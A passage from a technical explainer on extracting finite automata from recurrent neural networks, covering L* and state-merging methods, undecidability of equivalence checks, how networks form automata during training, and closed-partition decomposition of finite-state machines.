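| Network, hidden size | L*: states | L*: seconds | L*: fidelity | k-means: states | k-means: seconds | k-means: fidelity |
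|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 67.8 | 31 | 88% | 6.4 | 53 | 67% |
| LSTM, 100 | 23.4 | 21 | 99% | 12.0 | 63 | 74% |
| LSTM, 500 | 10.0 | 16 | 100% | 11.6 | 251 | 89% |
| GRU, 50 | 76.2 | 29 | 92% | 12.4 | 28 | 83% |
| GRU, 100 | 23.3 | 14 | 100% | 10.5 | 27 | 94% |
| GRU, 500 | 10.0 | 12 | 100% | 10.0 | 93 | 98% |

Larger networks gave smaller automata. The LSTMs of size 50 were only 91% accurate on their task, and the extra states in their automata partly reflect their mistakes. The limit of 31 clusters put k-means at a disadvantage on such networks, but it does not explain the lower fidelity for the largest LSTMs, for which ten states were enough. The lower fidelity does not come from leaving out the memory cell either, because Weiss and colleagues include it in an LSTM's hidden state. They do not explain the difference between LSTMs and GRUs.

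A grid with two intervals per unit did much worse. Some of the resulting DFAs had more than 100,000 states on average when the 500-second limit expired, and many transitions were still missing. For the largest networks on ten-state languages, none of the random strings of 50 or more symbols had a complete path through the DFA.

L* does not always need the partition. With random strings as its only source of counterexamples, it also recovered all the Tomita languages, in about ten seconds each. The partition did better than random strings on balanced parentheses, where the strings may also contain any of 26 letters. This language is not regular, but a DFA can recognise it up to a fixed nesting depth. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses that balance.

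Using the partition to find counterexamples, L* extracted DFAs from both a GRU and an LSTM within 400 seconds that handled nesting up to depth 8. With random search, the DFAs reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. For the GRU, the partition produced the counterexample (()) in 1.2 seconds, while random search took 32.6 seconds to find (()i)ma, which contains the same nested pair and three irrelevant letters.

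### Errors in networks with perfect scores

The search for counterexamples also exposed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues trained three networks on 20,000 or 40,000 strings each, and all three correctly classified every string in their training sets and their 2,000-string test sets.

| Network | Strings it should accept | Strings it wrongly accepted | States in the last DFA |
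|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | simple email addresses | 25.net, 5x.nem, 2hs.net | 134 |
| LSTM | digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with letters anywhere | aca11, blw11 | 118 |
| GRU | lists without nesting, in a simplified data format | [S, and [0,F | 441 |

The search found the first email error, 25.net, which has no @ sign, 1.6 seconds after the preceding conjecture. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than one the experimenters had supplied. K-means with up to 100 clusters returned a DFA that rejected every string.

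After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct DFA for the digit language, with seven states including the garbage state. The equivalence check did not accept this DFA, and 85 seconds later it found that the network accepted aca11. The final DFA agreed with the network on every training string and on at least 99.9% of sampled strings of each length.

The seven-state DFA also agreed with the network on every training and test string, because the network had made no errors there. Fidelity on those strings is therefore no basis for choosing between it and the 118-state DFA. The smaller machine describes the rule that the network nearly follows, and the larger one includes the rare exceptions. Someone debugging the network needs those exceptions, but they may make a simple structure harder to see for someone trying to understand the network.

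None of these three extractions finished within its 400-second limit. The 134-state DFA for the email network was hardly better than chance on the training set, and Weiss and colleagues suspect no small DFA could describe that network. The balanced-parentheses GRU, which also had a perfect training score, accepted a deeply nested string with unbalanced parentheses.

### When extraction runs out of time

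In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues studied slow extractions using random languages with ten states and ten symbols. Their LSTMs and GRUs learned these languages to an accuracy of only 74% to 79%, and none of the extractions reached equivalence. For LSTMs of size 50, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average size of the extracted DFA from 116 to 810 states, but increased fidelity on long strings only from 85% to 90%.

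L* used most of this time. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on a single revision of the conjecture. The final partitions had about 1,030 cells, so conflicts had added only a few cells to the initial 1,024. A DFA built directly from those cells would have had a fidelity of only 61% to 70%.

Extraction can also stop too early. When Weiss and colleagues removed the large first split and the random checks, the method often accepted a DFA with about two states. Fidelity then fell to between 54% and 75% for most groups of networks.

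### Why no perfect equivalence check exists

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that some comparisons between RNNs and automata are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The theorems concern networks that assign a weight to each string. Such a network gives a probability to each possible next symbol, including an end marker, and a string's weight is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and the end marker.

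The main result applies to networks with one hidden layer, weights of unlimited precision and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera use one hidden unit that stays at 0 until the simulated machine halts, then switches to 1. While the unit is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 each to the symbol a and the end marker, so a string of n a's has weight 1/2^(n+1).

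A one-state automaton can produce the same weights. The network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the Turing machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and probabilistic automata either, since a distance of zero would mean equivalence. Whether a given DFA accepts any string whose weight reaches a chosen threshold is also undecidable.

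The construction also works for networks that accept or reject strings. Suppose the network accepts only when the halting unit is 1. Then the machine never halts if and only if the network has the same language as a DFA that rejects every string.

Limiting the length of the strings makes equivalence decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that, for the ReLU networks, checking equivalence up to a given length is still EXP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

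Some approximate comparisons are possible. If the weights a network assigns to strings are known to form a probability distribution, one can decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than c on a single string. One checks strings in turn until the total probability of the remaining strings is below c in both models, since none of those strings can then differ by more than c. This works for any computable activation function. With a limit on string length, however, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely. The hardness result also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision.

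A real computer stores each hidden unit in a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability proof does not directly apply. But 50 units with 32 bits each allow 2^1600 hidden vectors, far too many to check one by one. L* extraction from a practical network must therefore use an incomplete equivalence check.

### Networks that output probabilities

Many RNNs predict the next symbol rather than classify whole strings as accepted or rejected. Weiss and colleagues turn such a network into a classifier by choosing a threshold t. The classifier accepts a string if the network assigns a probability of at least t to each symbol and to the end marker that follows. With t = 0.1, they extracted DFAs from an LSTM trained on strings of n a's followed by n b's. When time ran out, the DFAs were correct up to n = 20.

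A GRU trained on three kinds of brackets was less regular. The 24th conjecture had 26 states and recognised many correct nestings up to depth 3. The next had 47 states because L* had begun to include the network's errors. When Weiss and colleagues instead drew counterexamples from the network's own predictions, the first counterexample was 57 symbols long, and L* could not produce another conjecture within the 400-second limit.

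A threshold discards the probabilities themselves. A weighted finite automaton keeps them by using a matrix A_x for each symbol x, together with an initial vector α and a final vector β. The weight of the string x_1…x_n is

f(x_1…x_n) = αᵀ A_(x_1) ⋯ A_(x_n) β.

The observation table then becomes a Hankel matrix, whose entry for prefix u and continuation v is f(uv). In a DFA, each distinct row is a state. The minimum number of states in a weighted automaton is the rank of the matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. With the weights 1/2^(n+1), every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough.

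*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2025) proposes combining the Hankel matrix with the equivalence check of Weiss and colleagues. The method uses singular value decomposition to factor a finite block H of the Hankel matrix as H = PS. The automaton's matrix for symbol x is then A_x = P⁺H_xS⁺, where H_x holds the values f(uxv) and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse.

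Earlier spectral methods for RNNs fixed the prefixes and continuations in advance. Wickramasinghe and colleagues proposed a method that would add new ones from each counterexample and refine a partition of the hidden space when the partition caused the error. They had not yet implemented it, so its speed and accuracy are unknown.

The minimal weighted automaton is also less definite than a minimal DFA, because any invertible change of coordinates gives different matrices that assign each string the same weight. Its states therefore have no fixed identity, and one cannot directly group them into blocks as one can with the states of a DFA.

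### Infinite alphabets and transformers

L* must query every symbol from every state, which is impossible if the inputs are real numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) uses lattice automata, whose transitions carry ranges of inputs instead of single symbols. The method is passive, so it learns from recorded runs without queries. It builds a tree of the runs and merges states with similar hidden vectors, adapting the approach of Merrill and Tsilivis.

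To test their method, Slimi and colleagues replaced the two symbols of the Tomita languages with numbers from −10 up to 0 and from 0 to 10. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test inputs and had between one and four states, the same sizes as the minimal DFAs without their garbage states. The test was fairly easy, since only the sign of each number mattered. The method requires dividing the input range in advance, and grouping inputs that have different effects can make a faithful automaton impossible.

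Transformers compute each answer from all the symbols read so far and have no hidden state with an update rule h' = f(h, x). L* can still make membership queries to a transformer classifier, but the equivalence check of Weiss and colleagues needs an update rule to move from one cell to the next.

Random sampling avoids this requirement. Mayr and Yovine (2018) used it with L* to extract DFAs from any type of neural network, and the same procedure can apply to a transformer. If a DFA disagrees with the network on more than 0.3% of strings from some distribution, the chance of finding no disagreement in 1,000 random strings from that distribution is below 5%. The balanced-parentheses experiment shows why this guarantee is weak: important errors can occur on strings that almost never appear in the sample.

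### What the minimal DFA leaves out

L* looks for the smallest DFA that gives the same answers as the network. The extracted DFA therefore omits any distinction that the network stores but never uses in its answers, along with any independent parts that depend on that distinction.

For example, if a network for the even-length language from the first section keeps both parities in its hidden state, L* still needs only two rows to close the table, and its two-state conjecture is correct.

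The equivalence check may have four cells, one for each combination of parities. The EE and OO cells match the accepting state, and the OE and EO cells match the rejecting state. These matches don't conflict, because several cells may share a state. The algorithm accepts the two-state DFA and discards the four-cell machine.

Clustering loses the same distinction if it ends with minimisation, but one can inspect the automaton before that step. L* recovers the distinction only if it affects an output. If the network output both parities after every string, a version of L* for Moore machines would recover all four states.

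## Merging states, and the automaton that forms during training

L* starts with a small conjecture and adds states until it reaches the minimal DFA. State merging instead starts with a machine that has a separate state for every string in the sample, then combines states. It comes from grammatical inference, the study of how to learn grammars from examples. Merrill and Tsilivis adapted it to RNNs, using the network's hidden vectors to decide which states to combine. Their method needs no equivalence queries, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose the number of states in advance.

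### Building and merging a prefix tree

1. Take a sample of strings and create one state for each prefix of each string. A transition on x leads from the state for u to the state for ux. The result is a prefix tree, with the empty string at its root.
2. Run the network on the sample. Mark each state as accepting or rejecting according to the network's answer after that prefix, and store the hidden vector alongside it.
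3. Merge two states if they have the same answer and the cosine of the angle between their vectors is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. The merged state takes over all the transitions of both states but keeps only one of the two vectors.
4. If any state now has two next states on the same symbol, convert the machine to a DFA. Then minimise it.

The tree rejects every string outside the sample. Minimisation alone would not change this, because it preserves the set of strings a machine accepts. Merging states creates loops, which let the machine accept strings outside the sample.

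The two-unit parity network from the discussion of grids gives a small example. The tree below contains every string of up to two symbols.

| Prefix | Hidden vector | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 0) | accept |
| 0 | (0.82, 0.18) | accept |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.82) | reject |
| 00 | (0.72, 0.28) | accept |
| 01 | (0.28, 0.72) | reject |
| 10 | (0.28, 0.72) | reject |
| 11 | (0.72, 0.28) | accept |

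With κ = 0.1, two states with the same answer merge if their cosine similarity is above 0.9. Suppose the algorithm first merges the state for 0 into the state for the empty prefix. The merged state has two next states on the symbol 1, the states for 1 and 01, so the machine is no longer deterministic. Those two states have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and merging them removes the conflict. The accepting states end up in one group and the rejecting states in another, which gives the correct two-state DFA.

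A stricter tolerance can leave a conflict unresolved. With κ = 0.03, the algorithm can still merge 0 into the empty prefix, because their vectors have a cosine of 0.98. If it keeps the vector (1, 0), however, the states for 00 and 11 are too far away to merge with them. The merged state has two next states on 0, itself and the group containing 00 and 11. The standard way to resolve this is to track the set of states that the machine could be in and treat each set as one state of a DFA. Here the resulting DFA wrongly rejects 110, because the small tree has no transitions out of 11. If the algorithm had kept the vector (0.82, 0.18), it would have found the correct DFA. The order of merging can therefore change the result, although Merrill and Tsilivis expect this to matter little when merged vectors are nearly identical.

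Slimi and colleagues, who adapted the method to numerical inputs, distinguish two kinds of error. Merging states too coarsely can make the automaton accept strings that the network rejects, and a sample that is too small can make it reject strings that the network accepts.

### How close is close enough

Merrill and Tsilivis justify the cosine rule for networks whose tanh units are nearly saturated. Scale every hidden vector to length 1. In a fully saturated network with d units, each coordinate is then either 1/√d or −1/√d, and two different vectors are at least 2/√d apart. Suppose each actual vector lies within ε of its saturated version. Two vectors with a cosine of at least 1 − κ are at most √(2κ) apart, so they must have the same saturated version if

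√(2κ) + 2ε < 2/√d.

Their networks have 100 hidden units, so the right-hand side is 0.2. With κ = 0.01, the setting they used for most experiments, the condition holds if ε is below about 0.03. They did not measure ε for each network, because a very small κ followed by minimisation worked well enough in practice.

The experiments on language 2, the alternating strings, also included larger tolerances. At κ = 0.5 the method merged too many states, and the DFA accepted only the empty string. At κ = 0.4 the DFA was correct and almost minimal. At κ = 0.01 it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. A tolerance that is too small therefore does less harm than one that is too large, just as too many clusters do less harm than too few when choosing K in k-means.

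### Results on the Tomita languages

For each language, Merrill and Tsilivis built trees from 300 strings of ten symbols, half drawn from the language and half random. They repeated this with five samples and tested each DFA on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The method found the correct DFA in every run for languages 1 to 6 and in three of the five runs for language 7, where its accuracy averaged 99.6%.

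K-means with 20 clusters also recovered languages 1 to 6 from the same networks, but for language 7 it produced a one-state DFA with 57% accuracy. In the 2018 comparison by Wang and colleagues, Elman networks yielded no correct DFAs for languages 5 and 6. Merrill and Tsilivis also used Elman networks, but trained them on 100,000 long strings with a correct answer after every prefix, so the earlier failures may have come from the training as much as from the type of network.

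The trees could often be much smaller. About 25 strings were enough for language 5. For language 7, the method first found the minimal DFA with 135 strings but did not always find it even with 500. L* can query the network on any string it needs, while state merging works from a fixed sample.

### Compression after the network has learned the task

All the networks reached perfect accuracy on held-out strings within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), and Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more. For language 6, the network had perfect held-out accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs, but extracting the automaton from the later version took far fewer strings.

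Merrill and Tsilivis then counted the states that remained after merging but before minimisation. For languages 1 to 6, this number tended to fall as training continued, apart from some sharp upward spikes. They call this implicit merging, meaning that training itself seems to bring together hidden vectors that represent the same automaton state.

They suggest saturation as a possible cause, since the weights grew throughout training. They also mention grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They present both explanations as speculative, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

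### An automaton at every epoch

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, propose a mechanism for this kind of merging. They studied streaming parity, in which the network must output 0 if a string contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number.

Their network has one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, followed by a linear readout. They trained it on every string of up to 10 symbols, with small initial weights and without regularisation, meaning any extra term or procedure that favours simpler solutions. The trained network gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

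After each epoch, they extracted an automaton from the hidden vectors for all the training strings. Two strings shared a state if their vectors were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. At first the automaton had only a few states, because small random weights put all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which meant the network had in effect memorised its data. Once the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, reached zero, the states began to merge until every transition led back to an existing state. The error on long strings then dropped suddenly, at all lengths at once.

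States could also appear to merge if the whole hidden space shrank, since this would bring vectors within the threshold of each other. To rule this out, van Rossem and Saxe measured the average distance between hidden vectors and found that it never decreased during training.

### Why two hidden vectors merge

The explanation relies on continuity, meaning that nearby hidden vectors produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings require the same output, and the network is already right about the first. Moving the second string's hidden vector towards the first string's vector also moves its output towards the correct answer. Merging the two vectors can therefore quickly reduce the training loss.

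Van Rossem and Saxe turn this idea into a model of two strings, u and v, whose hidden vectors lie close together. They assume that the network is flexible enough for training to adjust the two vectors and the later outputs freely, and that the outputs vary linearly between the two vectors. The model uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h_1, h_2 | hidden vectors after u and v |
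| D | squared distance between h_1 and h_2 |
| N | number of continuations that follow u and v in the training data |
| P | squared difference between the network's outputs after u and v, averaged over those continuations |
| T | the same average for the correct outputs |
| S = P/D | how strongly the outputs depend on the distance between the vectors |
| r_h, r_y | effective learning rates of the hidden vectors and of the output maps |

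Training can reduce an unwanted difference between the outputs in two ways. It can bring the vectors closer, which lowers D, or make the outputs less sensitive to their separation, which lowers S. Van Rossem and Saxe assume that the vectors move only directly towards or away from each other. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that most reduces its loss, then changes D at the rate −r_h·W/2 and S at the rate −r_y·W/(2N). W is the same in both expressions and measures how the remaining error pushes on the pair. With k = N·r_h/r_y, the two rates cancel in the combination

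A = D − kS,

which therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

If u and v require the same outputs after every continuation, T is zero, and training stops changing the pair when P = SD reaches zero, which means S or D is zero. If A is positive, D cannot be zero, so S goes to zero and the vectors stay apart, with a final squared distance of A. If A is negative, D goes to zero and the vectors merge.

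For example, let D start at 1 and S at 0.3. With k = 2, A is 0.4, and the two vectors stay apart. Doubling the number of continuations doubles k to 4, so A becomes −0.2 and the vectors merge.

For a pair that requires different outputs, training ends when P equals T, which gives

D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + kT).

This is always positive, so the pair never merges. With k = 4, A = −0.2 and T = 1, the squared distance grows from 1 to about 1.9.

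To relate the condition to a whole network, let G be the average factor by which reading one symbol shrinks distances at the start of training. Small initial weights make G less than 1. Let m be the length of the shorter of u and v, and n the length of the shortest continuation. Longer strings begin with hidden vectors closer together, so D starts out roughly proportional to G^m. In the same way, S starts out roughly proportional to G^n. A pair with the same correct outputs then merges if

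C < N·G^(n − m),

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

### Three predictions and their tests

According to the model, vectors merge only if their strings require the same output after every continuation in the training data. Van Rossem and Saxe found 103,460 pairs of merged vectors in the parity experiment, and every pair agreed on all possible future outputs.

This check is weaker than it seems from the number alone. Two strings with different parities need different outputs even before any continuation, so a network that fits its training data cannot give them the same hidden vector, however it learns. The pairs are also not independent observations, since 456 strings that share one state form 103,740 pairs.

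Longer strings should also merge more easily. The shortest continuation in the training data is the empty one, so n = 0 and the condition becomes C < N/G^m. If G is 0.1, dividing by G^m multiplies N by 10 for strings of one symbol and by 10 billion for strings of ten. Strings of ten symbols have only 1 continuation in the data, compared with 1,023 for strings of one, but the shrinking distances easily outweigh this. Van Rossem and Saxe found that no agreeing pairs merged until the shorter string reached a certain length. Above that length, many pairs merged but others did not, perhaps because they never came close enough during training to interact.

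The model also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights, since these make N large and G small. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and tested the networks on 30 strings of 100 symbols. All the networks fitted their training data, but their accuracy on the long strings jumped from chance (50%) to 100% across a sharp boundary. The automaton remained a tree on one side of this boundary and became finite on the other. This result is the best evidence for the model, because accuracy on long strings does not depend on the threshold for counting states.

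Van Rossem and Saxe argue that if the training data contain every string up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's DFA, a finite learned automaton must be correct on all strings. This holds for parity if each of the longest training strings has merged with a shorter one, so that its transitions lead to correct states. The general claim seems too strong, because the data contain no extensions of the longest training strings. Two of these strings can have the same current answer but need different answers after more symbols, and nothing in the data would stop them from merging.

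Extraction also merges nearby vectors into one state, and Kolen's examples show that small differences between vectors can grow. The test on 10,000 symbols suggests that these differences did not grow in this network.

### Why the tree comes first

In the two-vector model, an agreeing pair only moves closer together, so the model does not explain why the network first builds a complete tree. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore studied a version in which the pair can also drift through the hidden space. If one vector drifts faster, the distance between the two grows before they merge.

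The hidden vectors of two strings are likely to drift at different speeds when the strings differ in length. The network applies its update rule once per symbol, so a change in the weights has more effect on the hidden vector of a longer string. In the experiment, pairs with a large difference in length were more likely to separate before merging. The later fall in the number of states came entirely from agreeing pairs that had separated earlier.

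### Other tasks and architectures

Van Rossem and Saxe also found the pattern on tasks defined by randomly generated DFAs of up to seven states. It persisted when they replaced ReLU with tanh, and when they added a sudden jump to the output function, though this made training noisier. The saturation in Merrill and Tsilivis's explanation may help merging in tanh networks, but it cannot be necessary, because states also merged in ReLU networks. ReLU units have no upper limit, so growing weights do not push them towards two fixed values as they do with tanh units.

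The results for transformers were less clear. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the hidden vectors did not merge, while the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell. That number depended heavily on the threshold. With much larger or smaller values, it stayed at one or at the maximum throughout training. A transformer also has no recurrent update, so merging two vectors does not create a loop that would let the model handle longer strings.

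The model describes only pairs of nearby vectors. It leaves out noise, regularisation, interactions across the whole hidden space, and the fact that one set of weights determines all the vectors and outputs. C is unknown, so the model predicts that a boundary exists but not where it is.

The architecture can matter more than such a general model suggests. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear RNNs that multiply the hidden vector by a matrix built from reflections and then add a term that depends on the input. With the added term, the networks fitted parity at the training length of 32 symbols but fell to chance at 512. Networks trained without the term were perfect at both lengths. Setting the term to zero after training also restored perfect accuracy, so the trained networks contained a working parity mechanism that the term disrupted. Removing the term did not reliably help on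 counting modulo 3, where the typical network still fell to chance.

### Redundant states

The length condition implies that some agreeing strings keep separate states. The hidden vectors of short strings start far apart, and training can stop the outputs from depending on this separation without removing it. The parity network therefore ended with many more than two states. It still generalised to long strings, because that required only enough mergers for every transition to lead to an existing state.

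For example, one five-state parity machine has separate states for the empty string, 0 and 1, and two more states, E and O, for longer strings with an even or odd number of 1s. From the state for 0, a 0 leads to E and a 1 leads to O. From the state for 1, a 0 leads to O and a 1 leads to E. After two symbols, the machine is always in E or O, which behave like the usual two-state machine.

Van Rossem and Saxe removed the redundant states with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard minimisation method. It starts with one group of accepting states and one of rejecting states, and splits a group whenever some symbol sends its members to different groups. The five-state example needs no splits, so the algorithm returns two states. It also returned two states for the automaton from the trained network.

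The redundant states in this example matter only for the first two symbols, but other redundant states could remain in use throughout a string. For example, a network might keep separate states for strings that end in 0 and strings that end in 1, although tracking parity does not require remembering the last symbol. Its four-state machine would consist of two independent parts, one for parity and one for the last symbol. Minimisation would remove the second part, as it removes the unused parities in the even-length language. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that two animals that have learned the same task may likewise have different but equivalent machines.

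## Testing a machine for independent parts with closed partitions

Every extraction method produces an ordinary finite-state machine, which a theory from the 1960s can test for independent parts. Juris Hartmanis published the first paper on the theory in 1960, and he and Richard Stearns set it out in full in their 1966 book *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines*. Their work grew out of circuit design. A circuit stores its state in several memory elements, and its wiring is simpler if each element can update without signals from most of the others. *Generalized Decomposition Theory of Finite Sequential Machines* (Curtis, 1967) extended the theory for NASA, and one intended use was in compact spacecraft computers.

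### Closed partitions and quotient machines

A partition divides a machine's states into non-overlapping blocks. For example, {0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5} divides six states into two blocks. A partition is closed if, for every symbol, any two states in the same block move to states that also share a block. Hartmanis and Stearns called this the substitution property. Textbooks such as Kohavi's *Switching and Finite Automata Theory* use "closed partition", and Yoeli's *Decompositions of Finite Automata* (1963), a short account of Hartmanis's early papers, uses "admissible".

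A counter modulo 6 has the states 0 to 5 and a single symbol, a, which adds 1 and takes state 5 back to 0. The partition {0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5} is closed, because a moves every even state to an odd one and every odd state to an even one. The partition {0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5} is not closed, because 0 and 1 share a block but move to 1 and 2, which are in different blocks.

The blocks of a closed partition are the states of a smaller machine, the quotient machine. On symbol x, block B goes to the block that contains δ(q, x), where q is any state in B. Every choice of q gives the same block because the partition is closed. For the even and odd blocks, the quotient is a two-state machine that switches state on every a. It always has the correct parity but doesn't record the counter's exact value.

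Minimising a DFA also produces a quotient machine, whose blocks never mix accepting and rejecting states. Other closed partitions may mix them. Their quotient machines track part of the original machine's state, which may not be enough to determine whether that machine accepts an input.

Every machine has two trivial closed partitions. One, called zero, puts each state in its own block. The other puts all states in a single block. Only non-trivial closed partitions, if there are any, reveal structure.

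Two operations combine partitions. The blocks of the product π₁·π₂ are the non-empty intersections of a block of π₁ with a block of π₂. The sum π₁ + π₂ puts two states in the same block if a chain of states connects them, where each state shares a block of π₁ or of π₂ with the next.

Products and sums of closed partitions are closed. If p and q share a block in both partitions, so do their next states, so the product is closed. If p and q share a block in the sum, a chain of states connects them, and each pair of neighbours shares a block in one of the two partitions. Applying the same symbol to every state in the chain gives a new chain that connects the next states of p and q. Its neighbours still share a block in the same partition as before, so the sum is closed.

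The closed partitions of a machine therefore form a lattice. Any two of them have a product, which is the coarsest closed partition that refines both, and a sum, which is the finest closed partition that both refine.

### One closed partition gives a chain

A machine splits into a chain of two smaller machines if and only if it has a non-trivial closed partition. Suppose the machine has n states and π is such a partition. The chain can be built as follows.

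1. Take the quotient machine of π as the first machine.
2. Number the states within each block of π as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let τ be the partition that groups states with the same number. A block of π and a block of τ share at most one state, so π·τ is zero.
3. Take the blocks of τ as the states of the second machine. At each step this machine reads the symbol x and the current state of the first machine. If the two machines are in blocks B and C, these blocks identify a single state q of the original machine, and the second machine moves to the block of τ that contains δ(q, x).
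4. Start both machines in the blocks that contain the original start state.

After every symbol, each of the two machines is in the block that contains the original machine's state, and the two blocks together identify that state. If two blocks have no state in common, the chain never reaches that pair, so the transitions from that pair can be chosen freely.

Both machines have fewer than n states. The first has one state per block of π, and at least one block contains two or more of the original states. The second has as many states as the largest block of π, which cannot contain all n states because π has at least two blocks.

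Conversely, if the machine splits into a chain of two smaller machines, grouping its states by the state of the first machine gives a closed partition, because the first machine's next state depends only on its present state and the symbol. This partition is not the zero partition, since the first machine has fewer than n states. It has more than one block, since otherwise the second machine, which also has fewer than n states, would have to distinguish all n on its own.

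Yoeli extends the construction to longer chains. If each closed partition in a sequence refines the one before it, and the last is the zero partition, the machine splits into a chain with one component per partition.

### Two closed partitions give a parallel split

In a parallel decomposition, the parts read the same symbols but not each other's states. A machine splits this way into two smaller machines if and only if it has two non-trivial closed partitions, π₁ and π₂, whose product is zero.

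The split consists of the two quotient machines running side by side. Each can update on its own because its partition is closed. At every step, their states are the blocks of π₁ and π₂ that contain the original machine's current state. Since the product of the partitions is zero, these blocks share only that state. Each quotient machine has fewer than n states because neither partition is zero.

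Conversely, if a machine splits into two parallel parts, grouping its states by the state of one part gives one partition, and grouping them by the state of the other gives a second. Both partitions are closed, and their product is zero because the states of the two parts together identify the machine's state. Neither partition can be trivial, for the same reasons as before.

*Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata* (Gaži and Rovan, 2007) states this theorem for DFAs. It calls a split perfect if the numbers of states in the two parts multiply to exactly n. Otherwise, some pairs of part states never occur.

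### Finding every closed partition

Checking every partition of a machine's states quickly becomes impractical, since a set of just 15 states has more than a billion partitions. Hartmanis and Stearns gave a method that starts from pairs of states instead.

1. Choose two states and put them in the same block, with every other state in a block of its own.
2. For each symbol, look up the next states of any two states that now share a block. If those next states are in different blocks, merge the blocks.
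3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. Do the same for every other pair of states.
5. Add the resulting partitions together in all combinations until no new ones appear.

Steps 1 to 3 give the closure of a pair, which is the finest closed partition that puts the two states in the same block. Any closed partition that joins the pair must also include every merge from step 2, so none can be finer.

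Step 5 finds all the remaining closed partitions except zero. Let π be one of these partitions, and take the closure of each pair of states that share a block in π. Each closure refines π, so their sum does too. The sum also joins every pair that π joins, so it equals π.

### Counters modulo 6, 4 and 5

The counter modulo 6 has 15 pairs of states. Merging 0 with 2 forces 1 to merge with 3, then 2 with 4, and 3 with 5. The process stops with the even states in one block and the odd states in another. Merging 0 with 3 forces only 1 to merge with 4 and 2 with 5. Merging 0 with 1 forces 1 to merge with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, until every state is in the same block.

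| Pairs merged at the start | Number of pairs | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 0–5 | 6 | a single block |
| 0–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 0–4, 1–5 | 6 | {0, 2, 4 \| 1, 3, 5} |
| 0–3, 1–4, 2–5 | 3 | {0, 3 \| 1, 4 \| 2, 5} |

The sum of the two non-trivial partitions has a single block, so the lattice contains nothing else. Their product is zero, because no two states agree on both parity and remainder modulo 3. The counter therefore splits in parallel into a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3, and the split is perfect. For example, state 5 corresponds to remainders 1 and 2, and the next input a takes both counters to 0. The two parts respond to the same symbol at the same time, so they are independent only in the sense that neither reads the other's state.

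In the counter modulo 4, merging any of four of the six pairs of states forces all the states together, and merging either of the other two gives {0, 2 | 1, 3}. A single non-trivial closed partition lets us split the counter into a chain of two machines, but not into parallel parts. The first machine tracks whether the count is even or odd. The second can use τ = {0, 1 | 2, 3}, which separates counts below 2 from the rest. On input a, it changes state only if the first machine is in its odd state, just as written addition carries a 1 into the next column. Curtis points out that such parts can update simultaneously, since each depends only on the present states of the others. Here, the second machine uses the parity from before the update.

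In the counter modulo 5, merging any of the ten pairs of states forces all five states to merge, so the counter has neither kind of split. The same is true of a counter modulo any prime. The closed partitions of a counter modulo n correspond to the divisors of n, and the counter splits in parallel exactly when n has at least two different prime factors.

A counter modulo 8 also has a chain with a carry. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) build two circuits for this counter, which controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight coins. Both circuits store the counter's state in three bits. In one circuit, the codes follow a nested sequence of closed partitions. The first bit records whether the count is odd or even, the second switches when the first is 1, and the third switches when both the others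 are 1. In the other circuit, they gave the eight states random codes, and the next value of each bit depends on both of the others.

The two circuits implement the same eight-state automaton, but information flows one way in the first and in loops in the second. A closed partition therefore proves that a machine can run as a chain, but it doesn't show whether a given circuit runs that way.

Among the minimal DFAs for the seven Tomita languages, only the one for language 5, the two-parity machine, splits in parallel. The DFA for language 7 splits only into a chain, because its non-trivial closed partitions are nested. The DFAs for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 have no non-trivial closed partitions. Six of these seven standard benchmarks therefore cannot be used to test whether an extraction method preserves a parallel split.

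### Splits that save little

The parallel test can also succeed when the parts are hardly simpler than the whole. For example, a machine can store the last two symbols it has read, with states 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the newer symbol is on the right. Merging 00 with 10 forces no other merges, because reading x takes both to 0x. Merging 01 with 11 forces none either, because reading x takes both to 1x. The product of the two closures is the zero partition, so the machine splits into two parts with three states each.

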